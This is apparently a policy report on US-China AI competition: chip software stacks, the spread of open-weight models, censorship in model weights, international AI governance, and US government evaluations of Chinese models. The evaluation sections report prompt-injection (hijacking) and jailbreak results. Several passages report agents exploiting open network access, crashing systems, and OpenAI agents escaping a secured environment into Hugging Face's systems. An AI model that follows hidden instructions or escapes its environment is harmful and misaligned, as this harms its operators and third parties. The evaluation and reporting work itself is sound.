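CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, connects AI frameworks to the company's Ascend chips. Huawei said in August 2025 that it would make CANN open source. It also supports PyTorch, so developers can often move ordinary programs to Ascend without starting again. The specialised code that large laboratories write to get the most out of each chip is harder to move. Engineers have to rewrite and test it for Huawei's hardware, and a fault that appears only when thousands of chips work together can waste weeks.

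American export controls have given Chinese engineers a reason to do that work. But as long as Chinese laboratories could rent Nvidia chips abroad, their best engineers could keep writing for CUDA. The November 2026 rule on rented compute could therefore help CANN become the de facto standard inside China. CANN's prospects are poorer outside China, because Huawei cannot make enough chips even for Chinese customers.

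Applications send requests to a model through a programming interface, which sets the format of those requests. The format that OpenAI introduced became common across the industry, and DeepSeek and Alibaba both accept it. Supporting it makes commercial sense for a challenger, because customers can then try a Chinese model by changing a few lines of code.

Something similar happened with AI agents, models that carry out tasks using other software. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way for models to reach tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Google published a separate protocol for agents to communicate with each other. Anthropic and Google later handed their protocols to foundations under the Linux Foundation, which manages open-source projects. American companies thus set several of the industry's working conventions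 while Chinese developers were overtaking them in open-weight models.

### How far Chinese models have spread

Most counts of open-weight models come from Hugging Face. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Chinese open-weight models had caught up with or passed their rivals in capability and adoption. The Stanford researchers' download figures, given in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, put China only slightly ahead. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models, found a larger lead. The most recent count is from an August 2026 Hugging Face report, summarised by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body.

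| Source | Period | Chinese downloads | American downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, in The Decoder | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% of the total | 15.8% of the total |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Hugging Face, in CCPIT | 2026, to August | 2.045 billion for Alibaba's Qwen alone | 418 million for Google, 227 million for Meta |

The rows are not directly comparable because they cover different periods and sets of models. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads in the year to spring 2026 at 41 percent, far above the Stanford figure for an earlier year. Alibaba reports more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) says Qwen reached this total in six months, whereas CCPIT describes it as cumulative and across all platforms. The cumulative reading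 fits the other counts better.

Derivatives may be a better sign of influence than downloads because making one takes more commitment. A derivative is an existing model that someone has adjusted, for example to answer legal questions. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in March 2026. By August Hugging Face had counted 151,448, against 82,506 for Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba claims that Qwen has more than 300,000. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the basis for 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10 percent in November 2023.

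A download count does not show how many people use a model. Hugging Face records a download whenever software requests a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own computers may add only one. Small models also account for most downloads, with about three-quarters of those Lambert and Brand tracked going to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had roughly as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

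When Lambert and Brand compared large models only with others of similar size, two American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while China's DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer than expected. Automated downloads don't fully explain the Chinese lead, though. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese models handled 72.7 percent of the text processed by the leading open models in January 2026.

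Chinese developers lead among people who build on open models, but these counts exclude closed models, where American companies are far ahead. Luong cites a RAND Corporation estimate that American models received 93 percent of visits to the websites of leading chatbots in August 2025. ChatGPT had about 5.7 billion visits that December and DeepSeek had 451 million.

Luong warns that Chinese models could shape the architecture, data formats and security of AI systems worldwide. That is plausible for architecture, since developers copy designs that work well. But the popularity of Chinese models has not yet displaced the underlying American standards. A developer in Brazil who downloads Qwen, for example, will often get it from an American platform and run it on Nvidia chips through CUDA.

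### Do the models carry Chinese rules with them?

Chinese regulations require generative AI services offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values". In February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, which turned that requirement into tests. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the test for training data. The developer samples 4,000 items from a source and must reject the whole source if more than 200 of them (5 percent) contain "illegal and negative" information.

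Finished models are also tested. The developer must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. A separate set of at least 500 questions covers subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. To comply, a model therefore has to discuss Chinese politics in an acceptable way rather than refuse every political question.

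Only some of these requirements can carry over to a downloaded model. The choice of training data and the training on what to refuse leave traces in the weights. Other duties, such as suspending users who repeatedly try to get forbidden answers, apply to the company running the service. A foreign company that downloads the weights and serves customers outside China does not take on these duties.

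Traces of Beijing's influence are easy to find in unmodified models. Wong and Fedasiuk report that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989 and repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan. They add that the weights still reflect authorised political content after researchers remove basic filters, but cite no experiment. In *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*, Knight (2025), a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, also thinks the influence is hard to remove and suggests that some of it comes from pre-training on China's censored internet. Knight gives no measurements either.

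Perplexity, an American search company, tried to remove the refusals from DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025. It identified about 300 topics that the Chinese authorities censor, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model further on factual answers. After testing the new version, R1 1776, on more than 1,000 questions, Perplexity reported that it no longer avoided the topics and reasoned roughly as well as before. Because the company tested its own product on the kinds of question it had chosen to fix, the results were weak evidence about topics it had missed.

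In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for topics that models refuse to discuss, without choosing the topics in advance. Their program wrote the opening words of a model's answer so that the model would go on to name subjects it avoided, then checked whether it refused to discuss them. The program found 31 of 36 known topics within 1,000 prompts on a model whose safety training data were public. The researchers then tested Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and two modified versions of it, one from DeepSeek and one from Perplexity. DeepSeek's version showed signs of training in censorship. Perplexity's version largely avoided censorship at full precision, but when compressed to save memory, it gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

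Political content can therefore remain in downloaded weights, and a company that wants to can remove much of it without training a new model, though most users probably won't make the effort. The experiment with Llama also shows why counting models by country can mislead, since the underlying model was American but the political refusals came from DeepSeek's additional training.

### The dispute over China's standards activity

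Wong and Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argue that Chinese rules could spread even if American models remain the most capable. They report that in 2025 Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with ISO and the IEC, and that Chinese organisations tried to lead work on 285 international standards. China also promotes its approach through the UN and agreements with other governments, including plans for joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia.

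They worry most about governments that buy Chinese infrastructure and adopt Chinese rules along with it. Chinese companies have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. If a government that depends on this equipment copied China's data audits and content rules, Chinese models would already comply. An American company would have to build a special version, censor its product or leave the market. Google faced a similar choice over its search engine in China and withdrew in 2010.

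Sheehan and Feldgoise had argued three years earlier that Washington exaggerated this kind of danger. They examined 15 submissions from American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, to a government inquiry into Chinese participation in standards. One described an instance of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the problem existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledged that some organisations might have kept quiet because they feared retaliation in China or an excessive response from Washington. But people who worked in the standards committees privately gave them much the same account as the submissions.

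Sheehan and Feldgoise also gave reasons why manipulation usually fails. A bad proposal must get past other countries' experts, and companies can ignore it even if it passes. A large number of proposals may not indicate much influence, because the Chinese government pays companies for each one they submit and many are poor. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases of Chinese companies using standards in infrastructure deals to lock in customers, apart from some railways. Chinese experts told them that agreements to recognise each other's standards had "no substance".

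Sheehan and Feldgoise have the better argument about committees. The 505 figure counts proposals, not adopted standards, and covers every technology that ISO and the IEC deal with. Wong and Fedasiuk themselves acknowledge the debate over whether such numbers reflect skill or a pursuit of volume.

But companies cannot ignore a bad standard once a government makes it law, which is what Wong and Fedasiuk fear. The weakness in their argument is that they name no country that has adopted an audit of training data like China's, and much of the $22 billion went to telephone networks and surveillance systems rather than language models. Their warning is about a possibility, which Washington could monitor by tracking what countries that buy Chinese AI systems write into their laws.

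The European Union shows that setting rules does not require a leading AI industry. Europe's share of new derivatives fell from 58 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent in February 2026. Yet Wong and Fedasiuk report that Apple delayed several AI features there because of the EU's Digital Markets Act, and that Meta held back its Llama models. The EU had leverage because American companies wanted its customers. Indonesia or Brazil could use the same leverage on a smaller scale, whether American or Chinese models were more popular there.

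### What Washington has done

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and asked it to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. In February 2026 CAISI began an initiative on AI agents that supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into how to keep agents secure and establish their identity. American companies already have the most widely used protocols in this area, and the initiative builds on that. Even with this work, the United States may not send enough people to the slower international committees. Wong and Fedasiuk complain that the Trump administration has treated multilateral standards bodies as an obstacle to American innovation.

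The US government is also trying to spread American systems through sales. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export packages of American AI, each including chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The programme resembles the Chinese practice that worries Wong and Fedasiuk, since a country that buys a package also gets American interfaces and, if the chips are Nvidia's, CUDA.

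Other American policies make these packages less attractive. Buyers have to trust that the US government will not cut off their supply. Rai notes that it briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in the summer of 2026. The November rule on rented compute made it harder for many buyers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand to get advanced chips. A downloaded Chinese model keeps working whatever Beijing later decides, although its owner may have to do without updates.

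American companies have also responded to the demand for open models. OpenAI released two in August 2025, and Meta and Nvidia released new ones in the summer of 2026. If Lambert and Brand are right that a small lead in quality brings a large lead in adoption, better American open models could win back users quickly, at least for new projects.

Elbaum and Segal propose standardising the interfaces between models and other software, which would help users whichever country led. If every model accepted the same requests and connected to tools in the same way, a hospital using a Chinese model could replace it when it became unsafe or unavailable. Luong similarly suggests that Congress could direct American agencies to work on AI interoperability standards before Chinese models become the default infrastructure.

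However, common interfaces would make American models easier to replace too, which would reduce any leverage Washington might gain from American companies' dominance among closed models. They would also do little to help someone who has already adapted a model's weights switch to another model. The owner of a Qwen derivative could keep the training data and the application but would have to adapt and test the new model from the beginning. Even two models that accept identical requests may answer them differently.

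## Who is writing the international rules for AI?

Outside the technical committees, governments negotiate the broader rules for AI at summits, in the United Nations and, since July 2026, in a new organisation based in Shanghai. They argue about which risks are serious, who should test models and how poorer countries can get the technology. Nearly everything they have agreed on is voluntary. The main exception is a 2024 Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

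The United States helped start several of these efforts but began to draw back from some of them in 2025. Its influence over international rules has since declined, even though its companies kept their lead in closed models and computing power. This suggests that influence does not come mainly from market share.

### The summits and the testing institutes

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. The United States and China signed its declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They acknowledged that such models could do catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together, but set no limits on what developers could build.

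At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, including the point at which they would not release a model. Nine of the companies were American and one, Zhipu, was Chinese. The Chinese government attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

The summits then moved away from catastrophic risk and towards investment and access to the technology. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A year later in New Delhi, the United States signed a declaration along with China and more than 80 other governments, but its measures were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that the administration totally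 rejected global governance of AI.

Government testing institutes have their own network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, chaired by the United States. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members compare testing methods and have run joint tests of AI agents and of models in different languages. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, and Britain took over as coordinator. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) writes that the Trump administration's approach had narrowed the institutes' work to cybersecurity and alignment (whether models do what their developers intend). China set up a counterpart in 2025 but does not belong to the network.

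The newest agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, involves far fewer governments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

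### The United Nations

In August 2025, UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel nonetheless includes two American and two Chinese experts.

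The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Graylin and colleagues, it was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI governance. It received more than 1,500 submissions. Most submissions from non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized capacity building, which means helping countries acquire skills, data and computing power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI to help with all three.

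On 23 November Guterres went further and called on governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He cannot force them to, and Donald Trump had rejected global regulation of AI four days earlier.

### China's new organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global notes, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended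 the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling it a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023.

WAICO's founders included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Serbia. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by November there were 38 members. The 37 listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) do not include India, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Mexico or any major Western democracy. Those 37 have roughly 40 percent of the world's population, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate of nearly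 half the world's population, which is too high.

Under the agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state may join. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, ensuring that AI systems can work together, and supporting open-source development. According to Kazakhstan's summary of the draft, published by the legal news site Zakon.kz, the organisation is limited to civilian AI. The listed functions do not include inspecting developers or penalising members, so the Council has no obvious way to make a member adopt a standard.

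WAICO's first priority is capacity building, through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will also match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI and development. In July Xi announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union. The Chinese government made these promises and could keep them even if WAICO had no budget of its own. In August Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), wrote that little was known about the organisation's funding or how it would function.

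China became the first member to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, and was still preparing the organisation for full operation, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). According to the Russian business site Klerk.ru, the agreement took effect on 26 November, but that may be only the date Russia accepted it.

### A rival venue or a development programme?

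Some analysts see WAICO as a place for China to set standards without Western governments. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said in July 2025 that the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, another expert in the CEIAS collection, argues that WAICO can matter without replacing any existing body. If it trains officials and brings governments together, he says, Beijing's approach, including state control of information, may come to look normal to them. Those officials and governments could then promote it in more influential bodies, such as the UN.

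Others see it mostly as development aid. Blablová thinks it seems to group together work that China already does with individual countries. She expects it to bring Beijing more partners, more support for its positions at the UN and new markets for Chinese AI. Like Wong and Fedasiuk, she thinks Chinese norms could spread more through the technology than through documents.

Members' stated reasons for joining fit the development reading better. Kazakhstan wanted to gain access to other countries' expertise and narrow the technology gap. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told the news agency Interfax that membership would help sell Russian AI abroad, though Moscow also wants clear rules for foreign technology. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Western-led network of testing institutes, so joining one does not mean rejecting the other.

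Graylin concludes that the competitive reading is right about Beijing's intent and the development reading about what WAICO will do. That seems fair for 2026, but the standards work could grow. A working group that began by training regulators could later offer them a model law, and governments with few AI specialists might welcome one. Graylin recommends that Washington seek observer status, take part in technical work on evaluation and try to connect WAICO's programmes with the proposed UN fund. He argues that a boycott would leave China to lead on the subject developing countries care about most.

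### What the two governments want

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", the Trump administration complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It instructed the State and Commerce Departments to use America's place in diplomatic and standards bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation and to counter authoritarian influence, and did not propose leaving those bodies. Wong and Fedasiuk point out that, in practice, export controls have dominated the international part of the plan.

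Trump was blunter at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, where he opposed "globalist" regulation that could control or stifle "SI" ("super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general). He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, in the Chinese account of his meeting with Xi, Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. He has agreed to a separate AI dialogue with Beijing, so he objects specifically to rules made by many countries together.

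China's position goes back to its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Beijing proposed that every country should have an equal right to develop AI, that AI should stay under human control, and that the UN should discuss creating an international body to govern it. It also opposed exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries' AI, its term for American export controls. Washington has a practical reason to be wary of the initiative, because a global agreement on Beijing's terms would condemn export controls, the main American tool for slowing Chinese AI.

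The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 added a programme of work on computing infrastructure, open-source models, data, standards and safety testing, and included support for the UN's panel and dialogue. In Shanghai a year later, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cautions that, in China's case, human control of AI effectively means control by Communist Party bodies.

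Each side suspects the other of using talk of global rules to gain an advantage. Before Trump and Xi met in September, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted that Washington would use AI talks to push through global regulations that kept other nations permanently behind (quoted in Asia Times, 2026). Trump's speech in Shenzhen makes this prediction hard to believe, at least for regulations that would also bind the United States.

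### Does influence follow market share or participation?

American companies led in the most capable AI models during every episode in the table, so differences in market share cannot explain much of why the results differed.

| Episode | What Washington did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Drafted it and negotiated the text | The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors |
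| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Negotiated as an observer | Each government may choose how to apply the treaty to private companies, as Washington wanted |
| Network of testing institutes, November 2024 | Hosted the first meeting and took the chair | Members began joint testing |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Attended but refused to sign | About 60 countries signed anyway |
| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Voted against it | The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2 |

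Washington got more of what it wanted when it took part. Chinese open-weight models became much more popular between the first episode and the last, but that doesn't explain the vote on the panel well. American allies in Europe and Asia also voted for the panel, and their governments and companies still relied heavily on American AI.

This comparison is imperfect because the United States changed its aims as well as its participation. The Biden administration asked for general principles that most governments already liked, while the Trump administration wanted other countries to hold back from regulation, which would have been harder to win even with full participation. The Council of Europe treaty is the best evidence that taking part can matter even when a request is contested. Many European negotiators wanted the treaty to cover companies as strictly as governments, and the United States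 helped to win an alternative even though it isn't a member of the Council.

Countries with smaller AI industries have also gained influence by taking part in AI diplomacy. Britain started the summits and now coordinates the testing network. China won more than 140 co-sponsors for its own UN resolution on AI capacity building in July 2024, half a year before DeepSeek made Chinese models famous.

Chatham House argues instead that Beijing's push to lead AI governance would gain little support without models that people around the world want to use, and it points out that Moonshot released the powerful Kimi K3 just before WAICO's launch. The argument has some merit, because WAICO offers its members access to technology, and a country without good technology would have little to offer. But the 2024 resolution shows that Beijing could gather support before its models were popular. According to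 Chatham House, Chinese officials have talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign downloads of the country's best models. If China did that and WAICO's membership kept growing, the popularity of Chinese models would look less important.

Market share matters more when a rule has to change what developers do. An agreement on the most capable models has little effect unless the companies that build them follow it, and most of those companies are American. That is why the organisers in Seoul wanted their signatures, and why the absence of Google and Meta weakens the Paris Call. Washington can therefore make a global rule on frontier models ineffective by staying out, but it would have to take part to write one.

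### The case for staying out

A defender of American policy could reply that this influence is not worth having. The summit declarations, the UN panel and WAICO bind no one, so Washington loses little by ignoring them and keeps its freedom to act. It can control chip exports and negotiate with Beijing directly. Werbach partly supports this view. He expects American hostility to global governance to increase China's influence within international organisations, but thinks the organisations may become less influential. He also thinks the difficult problems of AI oversight will require direct involvement by both powers.

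The reply is strongest on legitimacy. By taking part, the United States would lend authority to bodies in which developing countries have most of the votes and China has wide support. A panel that the United States had helped to appoint would be harder to dismiss when it published something unwelcome.

A government can attend, argue and still vote no. Washington signed the New Delhi declaration without giving up any freedom of action, because the measures were voluntary. Because these bodies bind no one, staying away does a government less harm, but joining also carries less risk.

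Staying out also does not protect American companies if other governments write Chinese rules into their laws, which is the danger Wong and Fedasiuk describe. The Trump administration can reasonably judge that WAICO poses little risk while it is not fully operating, but American officials could influence a guideline more easily in a working group than after several parliaments had made it law.

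## What can Washington still see of Chinese AI development?

Washington can learn a lot about what a Chinese AI model can do once the developer has released it. It can learn much less about the models that developers keep in-house, the chips they train on, how they test for danger and what the Chinese government intends. Some of this information is missing because one government or the other cut off the contact that provided it. American rules drove American engineers out of advanced Chinese chip plants, for example, and some Chinese companies hold their leading researchers' passports. Other information was public all along but American officials neglected it, and more trade would not fix that.

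### Papers and weights

Chinese laboratories usually publish a technical report with each important model, describing its design, training and scores on standard tests. A few reports also include the amount of computing used. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model was unusually detailed. The company said it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours. It put the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

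Published weights let outsiders check some of these claims by running the model themselves. Outsiders can also look for traces of how the developer trained it, as researchers did when they searched a DeepSeek model for topics it refused to discuss. But the weights don't include the training data, a record of failed attempts, or a count of the developer's chips.

Safety practice is harder to judge. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. Their technical papers do report some bad behaviour by AI agents, such as exploiting network access that the test environment had left open, or crashing the company's own systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment, as OpenAI's agents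 did in 2026 when they got into Hugging Face's systems. Readers can't tell whether this has never happened in China or has gone unreported. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American federal law has no comprehensive requirement for public disclosure either.

Beijing also controls how companies disclose the software flaws that their models find. Zhipu, now Z.ai, kept a public list of flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had identified. It later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Colville cites this as a case where a company was willing to disclose information but depended on a government-controlled channel.

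### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem in steps before answering. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Many people in Washington had thought Chinese developers were much further behind.

DeepSeek had hidden very little. The V3 report and weights had been public for more than three weeks when R1 came out, and the company had shown an early version of its reasoning model the previous November. Many commentators treated $5.6 million as the cost of the whole project, although DeepSeek had said it wasn't. Anyone who had read the V3 report closely would have found both R1 and its reported cost less surprising.

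Washington's surprise at DeepSeek's progress counts against the claim that commerce brings insight. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia sold legally in China until late 2023, yet Washington learned nothing useful from those sales about what DeepSeek was building. More contact might not have helped much either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests that many Chinese officials had probably also underestimated how close China was to the frontier, and they had far better access to DeepSeek than any American.

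A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the government's AI testing institute, now called CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. The results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1's release.

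### How CAISI tests a Chinese model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Developers choose which benchmark results to publish, and a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training. CAISI therefore uses both public and private benchmarks. For most open-weight models, it downloads the weights and runs them on servers it controls, using the developer's recommended settings. It then reproduces one or two of the developer's published scores to check that its setup works, and gives American models the same tasks.

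CAISI combines the results using a method from school testing, which assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. If a model's ability is *a* and a task's difficulty is *d*, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

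In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by roughly 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI placed V4 level with GPT-5, which was eight months old at the time.

DeepSeek itself had reported that V4 matched American models that were only two months old. The two accounts differ mainly because they are based on different tests. On a public set of problems from school mathematics competitions, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made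 V4 look weak. These results are good evidence that a reader who relied on Chinese technical reports alone would overestimate the models.

By August 2026 CAISI had published five evaluations of Chinese models.

| Published | Model | What CAISI tested | Main result on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
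| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight capability benchmarks, and censorship in four languages | The best Chinese model up to then, but a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine capability benchmarks, and tests of security and safeguards | Level with an American model released six months earlier |
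| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with Britain's AI Security Institute | 41 tasks in writing attack code, and a simulated attack on a company network | 32% on the attack code, against 76% for the leading American models |

The evaluations also give some information about safety. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes hijacking, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. When testers used a common trick to get around refusals, the same model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

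GLM-5.2 did better nine months later. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It also refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused in ten exercises where the testers asked for working attack code without saying they meant harm. Zhipu had published no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so without CAISI there would have been little public evidence on any of them.

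CAISI found that political censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking varied greatly with the language used. Its answers matched about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. An American who tried the model only in English would have missed most of the problem.

The test of Kimi K3 was narrower but much faster. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The two institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark.

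That benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the 76 percent average for American models. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. No defenders were watching the network, so a success there doesn't mean K3 could break into a well-run company.

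### Is the gap growing?

Evaluators disagree about whether China's lag is growing or shrinking. CAISI's May 2026 chart shows it growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared that chart with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly constant gap. It suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. UK AISI, Britain's testing institute, found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

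These findings can all be right, because the British figure covers only hacking and the other two combine many fields. CAISI committed to a list of tests in advance, which makes deliberate slanting harder, though the list could still favour subjects in which American companies do well. All three measurements put Chinese models several months behind. Rankings change faster than that. Kimi K3 placed third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could reach nine months.

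Qian argues that Washington now neglects evidence that China is behind, the opposite of its mistake in January 2025. She writes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind for a year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. She thinks they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole industry. The published tests support her on general ability. Hacking is a harder case because of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model.

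### Why a released model is a poor guide to the next one

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The model scored 21 percent on ExploitBench, against 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had considered too dangerous for general release. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

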